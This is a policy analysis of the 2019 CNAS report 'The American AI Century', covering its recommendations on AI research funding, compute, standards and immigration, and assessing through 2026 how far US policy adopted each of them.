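# "The American AI Century: A Blueprint for Action": the 2019 CNAS plan for US leadership in AI

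## What the report argued and how it was received

*The American AI Century: A Blueprint for Action* is a list of 25 policy recommendations for keeping the United States ahead of other countries, especially China, in artificial intelligence. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington defence and foreign policy think tank, published it on 17 December 2019. The proposals cover research budgets, visas, espionage, chip factories, technical standards and export controls (rules that ban sending listed products or technology abroad, or require a government licence for it). Most needed action by Congress or the White House.

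### Authors, task force and money

Six people wrote the report. Martijn Rasser, who had worked in intelligence, was a senior fellow in CNAS's technology programme, and Paul Scharre was its director. Megan Lamberth and Ainikki Riikonen were junior researchers there, and Chelsea Guo was an intern. Michael Horowitz, of the University of Pennsylvania, was an adjunct fellow and later directed the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office.

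"The American AI Century" drew on a task force that CNAS set up in March 2018, with members from Cisco, BAE Systems, OpenAI and several universities (CNAS, 2018). Its co-chairs were Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence who had earlier run CNAS, and Andrew Moore, then dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University. At the task force's first press briefing, Work compared AI to the space race and called for a national AI agency (CNAS, *Transcript*, 2018). He repeated the comparison in his foreword to the report, but its recommendations do not include the agency.

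By December 2019 Work was also vice chair of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a temporary body that Congress had created to advise it. Moore was a commissioner too. Another early member of the task force, the computer scientist Lynne Parker, had become deputy chief technology officer of the United States. Because the same small group of people held roles across the task force, the commission and the government, it is hard to tell who originated which ideas.

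The online edition of the report names no funder. CNAS's general donors are public, and InfluenceWatch's *Center for a New American Security* reproduces the list for fiscal year 2020. Northrop Grumman and the State Department each gave at least $500,000. Google, Microsoft, Facebook, and Eric and Wendy Schmidt each gave between $100,000 and $249,999; Eric Schmidt chaired the NSCAI. The Semiconductor Industry Association and Applied Materials, which makes the machines that chip factories use, gave smaller sums. Chip companies stood to gain from the subsidies the report proposed, but its export controls would have reduced Applied Materials' sales in China.

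Critics have objected to CNAS's funding more generally. Responsible Statecraft's *American primacy on the menu for big industry donors at CNAS* (2021) cited a review of 50 large think tanks, which found that CNAS took the most money from defence contractors between 2014 and 2019. The article's examples concern bombers, military contractors and oil exports, so it gives no direct evidence about the AI work. CNAS replied that it takes no institutional positions and has a policy of intellectual independence. The article also reported that at least 16 former CNAS affiliates were in the Biden administration, which suggests access to government more than bias.

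### The setting and the argument

China had announced plans to lead the world in AI by 2030. The first Trump administration responded in February 2019 with an executive order, the American AI Initiative, which directed federal agencies to prioritize AI in their budgets but set no spending targets. A federal research plan with eight strategic priorities followed in June. On 4 November, the NSCAI issued an interim report that identified five areas for work: research, national security uses, talent, protection of American technology, and cooperation with allies.

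The NSCAI had not yet recommended much. At the CNAS report's launch, Work explained that the commissioners had deliberately held back because their final report was not due until March 2021 (CNAS, *Transcript from U.S. AI Strategy Event*, 2020). CNAS was therefore offering specific proposals about fifteen months before the NSCAI was due to finish.

"The American AI Century" begins by arguing that America's technological lead rests on federal investments made decades ago, which were essential to the transistor, the Global Positioning System and the Internet. It then presents figures for decline. Federal spending on research and development (R&D) fell from about 1.2 percent of GDP in 1976 to around 0.7 percent in 2018. The US share of global R&D, public and private, fell from 69 percent in 1960 to 28 percent in 2016. Between 2000 and 2015, China accounted for 31 percent of the growth in global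 R&D and the United States for 19 percent.

These figures support a narrower claim than the one the report bases on them. A country's share can shrink while its spending grows. The report notes that total American R&D had held roughly steady as a proportion of GDP since 1996 while China's had quadrupled, so the falling American share reflects other countries catching up. The figures also cover every field of research, because nobody had good ones for AI alone, and the report acknowledges that Chinese government spending on AI was unclear. The evidence closer to AI is mixed. Alphabet, IBM, Facebook, Microsoft and Amazon together spent $80.5 billion on R&D of all kinds in 2018, against $9.1 billion for Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. But in 2017 American start-ups received less than half of the world's AI start-up funding for the first time, and China moved ahead.

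"The American AI Century" concludes that the government could no longer leave AI to industry because the US lead was shrinking. It calls the hands-off approach "the path of least resistance" and attributes it to the Trump administration, though it praises the administration's broad goals. Its best argument is that companies have little incentive to pay for risky basic research whose results anyone can use, so a strong private sector does not make up for a weak public one.

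The last step in the argument, made in both Work's foreword and the chapter on norms, is that the leading country in AI can shape the rules for how everyone else uses it. "The American AI Century" presents China's surveillance of Uyghurs in Xinjiang, with facial recognition gates between neighbourhoods, as the alternative. This is the weakest part of the argument. The main international example of norm-setting is the set of AI principles that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, agreed in May 2019. The United States endorsed those principles alongside many other countries, and its technical lead seems to have had little to do with the result.

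### The 25 recommendations

| Area | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Research and development (3) | Raise federal AI research funding to $25 billion a year by fiscal 2025; encourage private research through tax credits and access to government data; promote joint research with other countries |
| Human talent (5) | Expand AI and science education; increase funding for university researchers; raise the cap on H-1B visas for skilled workers and lift it for holders of advanced degrees; put AI specialists on the Labor Department's list of shortage occupations; create a visa tied to ten years of work in the United States |
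| Illicit technology transfer (3) | Give small firms more help with cyber defence; let consular officials refuse visas on signs of espionage risk; improve cooperation between counterintelligence officials and universities |
| AI hardware (5) | Make computing power more affordable; agree export controls on chipmaking equipment with allies; subsidise the retooling of American chip factories; secure chip supply through public-private partnerships; build factories jointly with allies |
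| AI norms (3) | Lead in setting norms for AI use; work on norms with allies; update export controls so that American research does not support human rights abuses |
| Government readiness (4) | Reform hiring and train officials in AI; fund agencies to adopt AI; modernise government IT; settle on a federal definition of AI |
| Standards and measurement (2) | Create a White House subcommittee on AI standards and measurement; set up a permanent effort to track AI progress worldwide |

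Some of the report's recommendations are much more precise than others. The research target has a sum and a date, so anyone can check whether it was met, but "lead in establishing norms" has neither, and almost any administration could claim to be doing it.

In the foreword, Work tells readers who want "a primer on AI" to look elsewhere, and the report contains no scenarios or forecasts of advanced AI. It cites OpenAI's estimate that the computing used in the largest training runs was doubling every three and a half months to argue that universities need cheaper computing, but does not discuss what systems trained at that scale might be able to do. The proposed tracking effort would have looked for surprises, but the report does not suggest what they might be. By 2025 the debate had shifted, and Horowitz was co-editing the RAND series that includes *The Artificial General Intelligence Race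 and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), on competition to build systems with broadly human-level ability.

### The objection to racing

"The American AI Century" discusses the dangers of AI in one short passage of its chapter on norms. It distinguishes misuse, in which people put AI to unethical ends, from accidents, in which a system behaves unexpectedly. It also includes structural risks, a category taken from the researchers Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe. These include the ways AI can disrupt politics, the economy or society, and the ways competition can push people into using AI badly. The paper gives the example of actors "racing to develop the technology first and taking shortcuts on safety". The discussion then moves to facial recognition and faked media, and none of the 25 recommendations deals with racing.

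The report can be criticized for presenting AI to Congress as a contest in which the US is losing ground to China, which adds to the pressure to take shortcuts in testing. If each government thinks second place is intolerable, each has a reason to cut back on testing, and each will see the other's haste as proof that it was right to hurry.

People at CNAS knew this argument well. In 2018 the think tank wrote that an AI arms race without concern for safety "would be harmful to everyone", a passage quoted in PYMNTS's *Washington Finally Takes AI Seriously*. Scharre made the point more sharply in "Killer Apps", published in *Foreign Affairs* in spring 2019, where he argued that believing there is a race could lead every country to rush out unsafe systems, and that this was a worse danger than falling behind. The Bipartisan Policy Center, another Washington think tank, and Georgetown University's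 Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), neither of which opposed American leadership, warned in *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* that competitive pressure to deploy poorly understood systems could cause accidents and unintended escalation. Daniels and Chang (2021), also at CSET, objected that treating AI as one broad race can mislead American strategists.

The report contains no direct reply, but its recommendations and a remark at its launch suggest part of an answer. The report called for joint research with allies on making AI safe and reliable, closer government contact with safety researchers, and federal guidelines that covered accidents and structural harm. At the launch, Scharre said that the United States needed to lead partly in order to shape how the technology is used. On this view, the leading country has some freedom to be careful, and it is better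 for a careful country to lead than a careless one.

In a later CNAS report, Bill Drexel argued explicitly that the United States should extend its lead over China as far as it can, because near-equality between the two powers is itself dangerous and likely to start "a race to the bottom in norms" (quoted by CNAS, 2025). This reasoning holds if the lead becomes wide, stays wide, and the United States uses some of it to proceed cautiously. Nothing in the 2019 plan would have ensured that caution, and Beijing presumably sees an American effort to pull further ahead as racing.

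Scharre later took a more guarded position than the language around the report. In "Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory", published in the *Texas National Security Review* in 2021, he argued that military competition in AI does not meet the usual definition of an arms race, which requires abnormal growth in military spending. He remained worried about safety, because countries that believe they are in an arms race may still cut corners on testing. The 2019 report also never settles what winning would consist of, and Chivvis and Kahl (2025) were still asking what it means to beat China in AI.

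### Launch and uptake

CNAS held its launch event in Washington on 10 January 2020. Lamberth spoke on immigration and Riikonen on technology theft. Rasser then chaired a panel of Work, Parker and Olivia Zetter, the NSCAI's director of research and analysis. Work said bluntly, "We want America to win the AI technology race." Parker praised the "synergy" between the report and the administration's programme but declined to endorse the report's research budget, and insisted that the country already had a national AI strategy. Four audience members asked about women in science, military culture, the fragility of AI systems and lost jobs, but none asked about racing.

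Officials received the report warmly, but this is weak evidence of its effect, particularly because one of them had served on the task force. The Bipartisan Policy Center gave better evidence when it named the report among the work it was building on in its proposals for a national strategy. It drew up those proposals with CSET, and the two groups consulted two members of Congress, Republican Will Hurd and Democrat Robin Kelly. That gave the CNAS proposals a route towards legislation, but the groups also consulted officials, companies, civil society groups and academics, and they presented their effort mainly as a complement to the Obama and Trump administrations' plans.

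### Adoption and influence

Each recommendation gets one of four verdicts, based on what had happened by December 2026. *Adopted* means that the government did in substance what the report recommended. *Partly adopted* means that it did some of it, or did it on a much smaller scale. For example, if Congress had raised the H-1B cap but kept the limit on advanced-degree holders, that would count as partly adopted. *Not adopted* means that no matching policy followed, and *reversed* means that policy later moved the opposite way.

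These verdicts don't establish why the government acted. The CNAS report's influence is hard to isolate, mainly because the NSCAI was making similar proposals to the same audience with far more authority. In March 2020, three months after the CNAS report, NSCAI's *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020) called for more research money, a stronger AI workforce, American leadership in AI hardware, cooperation with allies and ethical use of AI, all of which have counterparts in the CNAS list. The commissioners also attached a funding table and draft legislative language, which brought their proposals much closer to law than a think tank's summary.

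The two efforts were also connected. Work, who signed the commission's final report with Schmidt, told the launch audience that there was "a lot of interaction" between the commission, Scharre's team and the White House. Ideas could have travelled in any direction, so an NSCAI proposal that resembles a CNAS one may have been borrowed, may have come from a common source, or may be a fairly obvious conclusion that both groups reached separately. Some of the ideas were older than both efforts. "The American AI Century" endorsed bills already before Congress on visas for Chinese military researchers and on research security, so a later law on either subject could match the report without having been influenced by it.

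Stronger evidence of the report's influence would be a sponsor or official who cites it, or a law that copies a feature unique to it. If the ten-year work visa appeared in a statute, for example, that would be hard to attribute to coincidence, while a rise in federal AI spending could easily have other causes.

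## Research funding, computing access and standards

### The $25 billion target

CNAS wanted the federal government to spend $25 billion a year on AI R&D by fiscal 2025, which began in October 2024. That was about five times its baseline for fiscal 2020, which combined about $4 billion in unclassified defence spending, according to a Bloomberg analysis, with the nearly $1 billion the White House had requested from Congress for civilian agencies.

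Raising the budget from $5 billion in 2020 to $25 billion in 2025 would have required growth of about 38 percent a year. At that rate, the budget would have risen to $6.9 billion in the first year, then to $9.5 billion, $13.1 billion, $18.1 billion and $25 billion. The last increase alone, $6.9 billion, would have exceeded the whole 2020 budget. CNAS set out no yearly path, but it wanted the increases phased in because agencies would need time to plan larger programmes and work out how to measure their results. Steady percentage growth suits that better than equal increases of $4 billion a year, which would have raised the budget by 80 percent in the first year.

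CNAS considered its proposed AI funding affordable because it equaled less than 19 percent of the unclassified R&D spending in the president's 2020 budget. AI's share of that spending in 2020 was under 4 percent. Unless Congress increased the total, the additional AI funding would have cut other fields' funding by roughly 15 percent.

The comparison with the Apollo programme is also weaker support for the report's case than it appears. CNAS put Apollo's cost from 1960 to 1973 at $288.1 billion, adjusted for inflation, but its yearly average of $37.7 billion covered all of NASA's spending. Apollo alone averaged about $22 billion a year over the 13 years that CNAS counted. The yearly AI target was higher than that, and also higher than the $23 billion that the report gives for the entire Manhattan Project, so it is hard to see it as "a modest sum in relative terms". Apollo also had a single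 goal that engineers could plan towards, whereas CNAS wanted the AI money to go first to risky basic science, such as methods without the limits of existing AI and new kinds of computing hardware, where nobody knows which projects will succeed.

At the launch event, Parker replied for the White House that the government first had to know what it was already spending. She said nobody had added up AI research budgets agency by agency until a few months earlier. The new total gave her a baseline for civilian work only. She agreed that more money would help but would not name a sum. According to the CNAS transcript, she called some people's suggestion of $200 billion a bit of an overreach, but added that "it's more than $2 billion".

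Her reply exposed a weakness in the target, because four-fifths of CNAS's baseline was defence money, which the new official count did not cover. The Pentagon's budget documents for 2020 listed $927 million for AI, using a narrower definition than Bloomberg's. With that figure, the baseline would have been about $1.9 billion, and reaching $25 billion would have required a thirteenfold increase.

### What the government spent

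The main source of funding figures for later years is the Networking and Information Technology Research and Development programme (NITRD), which coordinates computing research across federal agencies. NITRD has counted AI funding since the fiscal 2020 budget request, because the American AI Initiative required it. Its core count covers programmes mainly about AI. A broader count adds the AI work inside programmes with another main purpose, such as robotics or data management.

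The main figures below come from NITRD's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), with civilian and defence funding shown separately. DARPA is the Pentagon's advanced research agency.

| Core AI R&D, $ million | 2024 actual | 2025 estimated | 2026 requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian agencies | 1,555 | 1,604 | 1,252 |
| Pentagon, including DARPA | 682 | 754 | 582 |
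| Total | 2,237 | 2,357 | 1,834 |

The 2025 column shows what Congress appropriated, not what agencies spent. On the broader count, agencies requested $3.3 billion for 2025 and $2.8 billion for 2026.

Civilian AI funding grew after 2019, from nearly $1 billion requested for 2020 to $1.6 billion in 2025 on the core count, or about $2 billion or more including the AI work in other programmes. Some of that growth is probably due to relabelling. CNAS had warned that agencies short of money might relabel existing projects as AI.

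The second Trump administration then proposed cutting core AI research at the National Science Foundation (NSF), a main funder of university computer science, from $549 million to $412 million. NSF's total budget would have fallen by $4.9 billion to $3.9 billion, according to Axios' *Trump budget proposes big cuts to tech and science agencies* (2025). Congress largely rejected the cuts and gave NSF about $8.75 billion. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* found that all five agencies it covered received more for 2026 than the president had requested.

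Actual AI spending in 2026 is therefore probably above the requested figure, but the difference is not yet known. NITRD issued its supplement in May 2026, a year after the budget it describes, and the series has no figure for fiscal 2027. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP, 2024), a think tank that Eric Schmidt founded after the NSCAI closed, had already complained that the lack of standard, timely reporting made AI budgets hard to follow.

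Defence money is even harder to count. NITRD's Pentagon line for 2025 is less than a fifth of the $4 billion that CNAS started from, almost certainly because of a narrower definition rather than a collapse in military research. The Pentagon's own request for AI that year was $1.8 billion. For 2026 it asked for $13.4 billion under the heading of autonomy, most of it for drones and other uncrewed vehicles, including purchases. These figures overlap, so adding them would count some money twice. The line between civilian and defence spending is unclear even in the older civilian series, which NITRD describes as nondefence although it lists several Pentagon offices among the contributing agencies.

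The government still fell far short of the $25 billion target. If the broader count for 2025 was around $3 billion, the Pentagon would have needed another $22 billion of AI research to reach it. Based on Congressional Research Service figures, all defence R&D came to about $92 billion that year, so AI would have had to make up nearly a quarter of it.

The NSCAI also failed to get the larger sum it requested. Its final report asked Congress to double spending on civilian AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in fiscal 2026, and called for the Pentagon to spend $8 billion a year by 2025. CNAS's $25 billion had covered both. The federal AI research request for 2026 was less than a tenth of the NSCAI's civilian figure, even though it included some defence money. Because a commission that Congress had created could not get this money, CNAS's failure to get its own request funded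 is weak evidence of how well it made its case.

CNAS argued that stagnant grants were pushing professors into industry, and universities did receive some of what it wanted for them. The clearest new programme is the National AI Research Institutes, a set of university centres led by NSF, but NSF had invited the first bids in October 2019, before the report came out. Funding for the institutes fell from $118.5 million in 2023 to $69 million in 2024, according to NITRD.

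### Public research beside private spending

Company spending has since made both targets look small. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together spent about $410 billion on capital investments in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). The $25 billion target is about 6 percent of that. The two figures are not directly comparable, because capital spending is not R&D. Most of it goes to data centres, chips and power equipment, and much of that capacity serves customers, though companies also use these machines to train and test new models.

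CNAS warned in 2019 that the United States could lose its lead in AI unless the government spent far more. The government did not, but American companies still make the leading models. Officials also hoped for advances in methods that need less data. At the launch, Parker named China's greater access to data as America's main weakness and said that federal research into such methods could one day remove that weakness "almost overnight" (CNAS). The large gains of the next few years instead came mostly from training bigger networks on more data, which companies paid for.

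The argument that companies have little incentive to pay for basic research has held up better. CNAS's *Securing America's AI Future* (2025) accepts that private capital drives most progress, putting American private investment at $109.1 billion in 2024, almost twelve times China's. It recommends public funding where commercial incentives are weak, such as for making AI reliable and interpretable enough for national security work and for building tests for highly capable models. Testing is the strongest example, because a public tester can be neutral and can use classified information, advantages a company cannot easily buy.

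Some AI companies now fund and publish research on interpretability and safety, so the government would need to show what its own money adds. This is still a good case for steady funding of particular subjects, but it does not support the $25 billion figure, which CNAS did not calculate from a list of projects.

### Tax breaks, foreign partners and agency budgets

To encourage company research, CNAS wanted Congress to keep the R&D tax credit and consider other incentives, such as faster write-offs for laboratories and equipment. But from 2022, a provision of the 2017 tax law made companies spread deductions for domestic research over five years instead of taking them at once. Congress restored the immediate deduction and full first-year write-offs for equipment in July 2025. CNAS also proposed easier access to government data, where progress has been piecemeal. NSF, for example, has announced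 $83 million in awards for research data systems.

The United States has signed more international research agreements than it has set up joint programmes. It signed a declaration on AI research with Britain in September 2020 and a wider technology agreement in September 2025. CNAS had suggested cooperative research centres, shared grants and multinational prize competitions. NITRD still lists foreign partnerships among its priorities, provided they advance American security, competitiveness and influence.

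CNAS also wanted Congress to give agencies dedicated money for adopting AI. The Biden administration requested $3 billion for this in fiscal 2025, but Congress funded that year mainly by extending the previous budget. Agencies got a cheaper option in August 2025, when the General Services Administration, the government's buying agency, announced deals with OpenAI and Anthropic to provide their chatbots for $1. These introductory prices help agencies start using AI, but they do not cover the cost of training staff or cleaning up data.

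Old computer systems remain an obstacle. In 2021 Congress put $1 billion into a fund for modernising federal technology. That year the Pentagon cancelled JEDI, the cloud contract CNAS had cited as a sign of progress, and later replaced it with contracts for four companies. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, reported in 2025 that about 80 percent of federal IT spending still went on running and maintaining existing systems.

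### Computing for universities

CNAS wanted the government to help universities, start-ups and schools get affordable compute, the processing power needed to train and run AI. NSF already had two programmes that gave researchers access to commercial cloud services, and CNAS asked Congress to expand them. It also proposed tax incentives for companies that donated compute to universities or sold it to them at a discount.

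The report's evidence on computing costs was poor. CNAS put the cloud computing for AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, at around $35 million, and cited a page on a personal website. For AlphaStar, DeepMind's player of the video game StarCraft II, it gave a figure of up to $100 million and cited a blog post whose title is about OpenAI Five, a different company's system for a different game. DeepMind had access to Google's own chips, so the rental price would overstate what it paid in any case. The report's chapter on talent gives a more relevant figure of tens of thousands of dollars to train a single model. That is enough to strain an academic budget, so the recommendation does not depend on the larger figures.

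The federal response went beyond cloud credits. Fei-Fei Li and John Etchemendy of Stanford University had campaigned for a national research cloud, and in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020 Congress ordered a task force to plan one. In January 2023 the task force proposed a National AI Research Resource, which would give researchers computing, data and training at a cost of $2.6 billion over six years. Congress did not provide that sum, but NSF started a pilot in January 2024 with resources from federal agencies and companies.

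The pilot has supported more than 800 research projects and has over 25 private partners, according to NSF. Kelley (2026) reported in *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure* that the pilot was due to expire in January 2026, but that NSF is now making it permanent. On 1 September, Bruch (2026) announced in *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem* that the San Diego Supercomputer Center will run a new operations centre with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure* (Bennet, 2026) describes a $100 million programme of regional computing hubs, beginning with ten, that NSF launched in August.

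These are modest sums. NSF planned to award the operations centre up to $35 million over a maximum of five years, or about $7 million a year. According to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, a summary of the call for bids, the award covers management and coordination but not research or new infrastructure. The computers have to come from other budgets and from donors. Companies have contributed even though Congress never passed the tax incentive that CNAS proposed, but they can stop. In 2025 CNAS urged NSF to keep and expand the resource, while acknowledging that it offers only a fraction of what the leading companies have.

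### Standards, a definition and tracking

The National AI Initiative Act became law on 1 January 2021 as part of the annual defence act, over President Trump's veto. It set up a White House office to coordinate AI research and gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) new work on AI risk. It also authorised about $4.8 billion for NSF's AI programmes over five years, though Congress must provide the money separately. The act overlaps with several CNAS proposals, but senators had introduced a bill with many of the same features in May 2019, seven months before the report.

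CNAS proposed a new standards subcommittee of the National Science and Technology Council, the White House body that coordinates research agencies. The White House science office and NIST would lead it together. It would choose what to measure, write guidelines for assessing the risks of AI systems, and advise on which tests companies could run for themselves and which the government should run. A subcommittee on machine learning already covered standards, but CNAS considered its remit too broad.

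The White House did not create the subcommittee in that form, and NIST took on most of the work. In January 2023, NIST published the AI Risk Management Framework, which the 2020 act had ordered. Organisations that follow the framework assign responsibility for AI risks, identify possible harms in context, measure them and act on them. This is close to the guidelines CNAS had in mind, although companies do not have to follow it.

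Government testing came later, through the AI Safety Institute that the Commerce Department set up inside NIST in 2023 and renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. The centre tests American and foreign models, especially for security risks, and works with companies through voluntary agreements. It is arguably more useful than the body CNAS proposed, since a committee of officials cannot run tests. But the department created it by administrative action, without the permanent mandate that CNAS thought essential.

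CNAS also called for a federal definition of AI, without mentioning that the law already contained one. The defence act for fiscal 2019, which the report cites for creating the NSCAI, lists five kinds of system or technique that count as AI, including systems that learn from data and systems that perform tasks in unpredictable conditions without much human oversight. This fits quite well with CNAS's request for a definition that was "richly descriptive, not pithy". Congress then added a shorter definition in the 2020 act, which describes AI roughly as a machine-based system that pursues objectives set by humans by making predictions, recommendations or decisions. Both remain in use. Trump's January 2025 order on AI relies on the shorter version, while White House guidance from that April on how agencies use AI relies on the longer one. Having two definitions makes it harder to count AI spending,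 which was one of CNAS's main reasons for wanting a single definition.

The last of these proposals was permanent horizon scanning, the systematic tracking of technical and foreign developments so that a breakthrough does not surprise the government. Under the plan, defence, homeland security and intelligence officials would meet regularly with outside researchers, and the meetings would lead to both public and classified reports. CNAS suggested case studies on subjects such as the control of autonomous drones.

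Several bodies now do parts of this work. The machine learning subcommittee is responsible for watching for important milestones in AI, according to NITRD's supplement for fiscal 2025, but it had that duty before the CNAS report. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation has published evaluations of Chinese models, including DeepSeek's. In the defence act for fiscal 2026, Congress told the Pentagon to form a steering committee on the future of AI to forecast how advanced models will develop and follow rival countries' work. This committee is the closest match to the proposal, but it is temporary and serves only the Pentagon.

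### Verdicts on ten recommendations

| Recommendation | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| $25 billion a year for AI R&D by fiscal 2025 | Not adopted | No budget came near it; the visible rise in civilian funding was about $1 billion, against a proposed increase of $20 billion |
| Private R&D incentives and data access | Partly adopted | Congress kept the tax credit and restored faster write-offs in 2025; access to government data improved only piecemeal |
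| International R&D | Partly adopted | Agreements with allies, but little of the joint funding CNAS suggested |
| University research funding | Partly adopted | New AI institutes, with unsteady funding |
| Affordable compute | Adopted | The National AI Research Resource does in substance what CNAS wanted, on a small scale and without the tax incentive |
| Agency budgets for AI | Partly adopted | Some defence money and cheap access to chatbots; Congress did not fund the $3 billion request as a new programme |
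| IT modernisation | Partly adopted | New money and cloud contracts, but old systems still absorb most spending |
| Federal definition of AI | Partly adopted | Congress wrote a second definition and left the first in use |
| Standards subcommittee | Partly adopted | NIST does much of the work, without the proposed subcommittee |
| Permanent horizon scanning | Partly adopted | Several bodies track AI, but none has the permanent, government-wide role CNAS described |

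## Recruiting talent and guarding against espionage

### Schooling and immigration

CNAS thought the United States had too few people who could do AI research or put AI to use. It wanted better schooling and easier immigration. It expected that developing a new cohort of American-born scientists and engineers would take a generation, whereas employers could recruit skilled immigrants immediately. Foreign nationals already made up more than half of the country's top AI talent.

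CNAS asked Congress to provide $4 billion for Computer Science for All or a similar school program. President Obama had proposed Computer Science for All, but it had never received the money. CNAS also proposed NSF grants for school districts to write AI courses and train teachers, and tax credits for companies that taught technical skills. It thought most of the AI workforce would be programmers with bachelor's or master's degrees who could apply existing methods, so it did not expect most students in these programs to become researchers.

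Congress never provided the $4 billion. In April 2025 President Trump signed an order creating a White House task force on AI education and a national student competition. The order also told the Education Department to favour AI in its existing grants for teacher training, but it provided no new money. That spring, NSF cancelled hundreds of science education grants.

CNAS's case for immigration relied partly on a shortage of AI specialists that it admitted it could not measure. Its notes give two estimates of the number of specialists worldwide, roughly 300,000 and 36,524. The main text instead cites shortages in related fields, such as 300,000 unfilled cybersecurity jobs in the United States, which are weak evidence of a shortage in AI. The figure for top talent is better evidence because it shows that the United States depends on foreign researchers, whatever the size of the shortage.

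### Raising the H-1B cap

The H-1B is a temporary visa that requires an employer to sponsor the worker. Congress allows 85,000 new ones a year, including 20,000 for people with graduate degrees, and has not changed the total since 2005. Employers filed 236,000 applications in 2017, so at most about 36 percent could have succeeded.

Officials were also refusing more people. CNAS put the denial rate for new applicants at 6 percent in fiscal 2015 and 32 percent in fiscal 2019. The second figure comes from a brief published in April 2019, halfway through the fiscal year, and the full-year rate was about 21 percent. The increase came from the first Trump administration's stricter reading of who qualified. After courts rejected that reading, the rate fell to about 4 percent by fiscal 2021, without any action by Congress.

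Besides the higher cap and the exemption for advanced degrees, CNAS wanted simpler paperwork and a share of visas reserved for start-ups and smaller technology firms. It proposed reserving visas because Amazon, Microsoft, Intel and Google could afford the lawyers and won a large share of the approvals.

The proposal was an imprecise way to recruit AI researchers, because the exemption would have covered an accountant with a master's degree as well as a machine learning specialist. CNAS also gave no figure for the new cap. Universities and nonprofit research institutes were already exempt from the cap, so the change would have helped companies much more than academic laboratories.

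### Schedule A

To sponsor someone for a green card, which grants permanent residence, an employer must usually first advertise the job and prove to the Labor Department that no qualified American is available. Schedule A is the department's list of occupations that it already accepts have a shortage of workers, mainly nursing and physical therapy. CNAS wanted to add skilled AI technologists to the list so that employers could skip this step and go straight to the immigration petition.

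That would have saved months of work but added no green cards. The law allows about 140,000 employment-based green cards a year and generally limits each country to 7 percent of them, so an Indian engineer would have joined the queue sooner but still waited years, possibly decades.

In October 2023 President Biden told the Labor Department to look at the idea, and that December the department asked the public whether Schedule A should cover more science and technology jobs. It had issued no rule when Biden left office. The Institute for Progress (2025), a Washington think tank, listed attracting and retaining AI talent among six priorities in its advice on the second Trump administration's AI Action Plan. The plan, published in July 2025, proposed no immigration measures.

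### The ten-year visa

CNAS's most original proposal was the "F-prime" visa. Meera, a hypothetical engineering graduate from Pune, has a place on a two-year master's course in machine learning that starts in 2021.

An ordinary student visa requires a foreign student to intend to go home afterwards, but the proposed F-prime visa would let her plan to stay. To get one, she would need a place on a pre-approved AI-related graduate programme, and the FBI and the State Department would have to vet her. She would also have to promise, before her first class, to work in AI in the United States for at least ten years after graduating.

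When she graduates in 2023, she receives a conditional green card that lasts ten years. No employer sponsors it, so she can change jobs or start a company. In 2032, after nine years of work, she can apply for permanent residence or citizenship, which she receives once she completes the tenth year.

According to a footnote, Meera faces a fine and visa restrictions if she breaks the agreement early. Counterintelligence officials would also reinvestigate her periodically.

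CNAS placed the conditional green card in the EB-1 category, for people of extraordinary ability, which has about 40,000 places a year and the same per-country limits. It did not say whether F-prime graduates would count towards those limits, a detail the scheme needs in order to work. If they did, Meera could finish her degree and find no green card available.

CNAS also didn't say who would decide what counts as AI work. Suppose that in 2028 Meera takes a job running a hospital's data systems, or loses her job and spends a year teaching. An official would have to decide whether she had broken her promise, and she could be fined and lose her right to stay. Because so many software jobs now involve AI, the test would be either very loose or fairly arbitrary.

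The scheme would also have appealed most to people from countries with long green card queues. A German graduate with a good job offer could probably get a permanent green card in a few years, and would have little reason to commit to ten years. Indian and Chinese graduates would have gained much more from the scheme, so it would have drawn heavily on China, the country whose applicants CNAS most wanted to screen.

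Congress has not created the F-prime. It came closest to creating a new route in 2022, when the House voted to exempt people with science doctorates from the green-card limits, without requiring a ten-year commitment. Negotiators dropped the measure from the final law.

### Whether more visas hurt American workers

Critics argue that these programmes let employers replace Americans with cheaper foreign staff. CNAS replied that American workers in AI and computer science did not need protection, because demand far exceeded the supply of American-born researchers.

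That reply is less convincing now for junior programmers. When Trump restricted the H-1B in September 2025, his proclamation cited unemployment of 6.1 percent among recent computer science graduates and 7.5 percent among computer engineers. Few of those graduates are AI researchers, and a country can have too many entry-level coders while it is short of experienced researchers, but the uncapped visas CNAS proposed would have admitted both.

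Tax rules add to the critics' case. Optional Practical Training (OPT) lets foreign students work for a year after graduating, or up to three years in science and technology fields. In a letter attacking the programme, the Office of Senator Schmitt (2025) pointed out that these workers are exempt from federal payroll taxes. An employer therefore saves 7.65 percent of a typical graduate's salary by hiring a foreign student instead of an equally good American, and this tax advantage is hard to defend on grounds of talent.

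The best evidence on jobs comes from the H-1B lottery, because chance decides which firms get workers. Economists Kirk Doran, Alexander Gelber and Adam Isen studied the lotteries for fiscal 2006 and 2007 and found that additional H-1B workers largely crowded out other employees at the winning firms. Parag Mahajan and four colleagues studied the next lottery and found that winning firms grew without displacing many American-born workers. Both studies cover firms hiring for all kinds of skilled work, long before the AI boom, so neither is conclusive about AI jobs.

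### The $100,000 fee

Policy has since moved away from what CNAS wanted. The White House's *Restriction on Entry of Certain Nonimmigrant Workers* (2025) imposed a $100,000 payment on new H-1B petitions for workers abroad. The usual cost had been $2,000 to $5,000, according to Reuters' *Trump extends push for US$100,000 H-1B visas by another year* (2026). The order did not apply to renewals or to people already in the country on student visas, who make up a large share of new H-1B workers.

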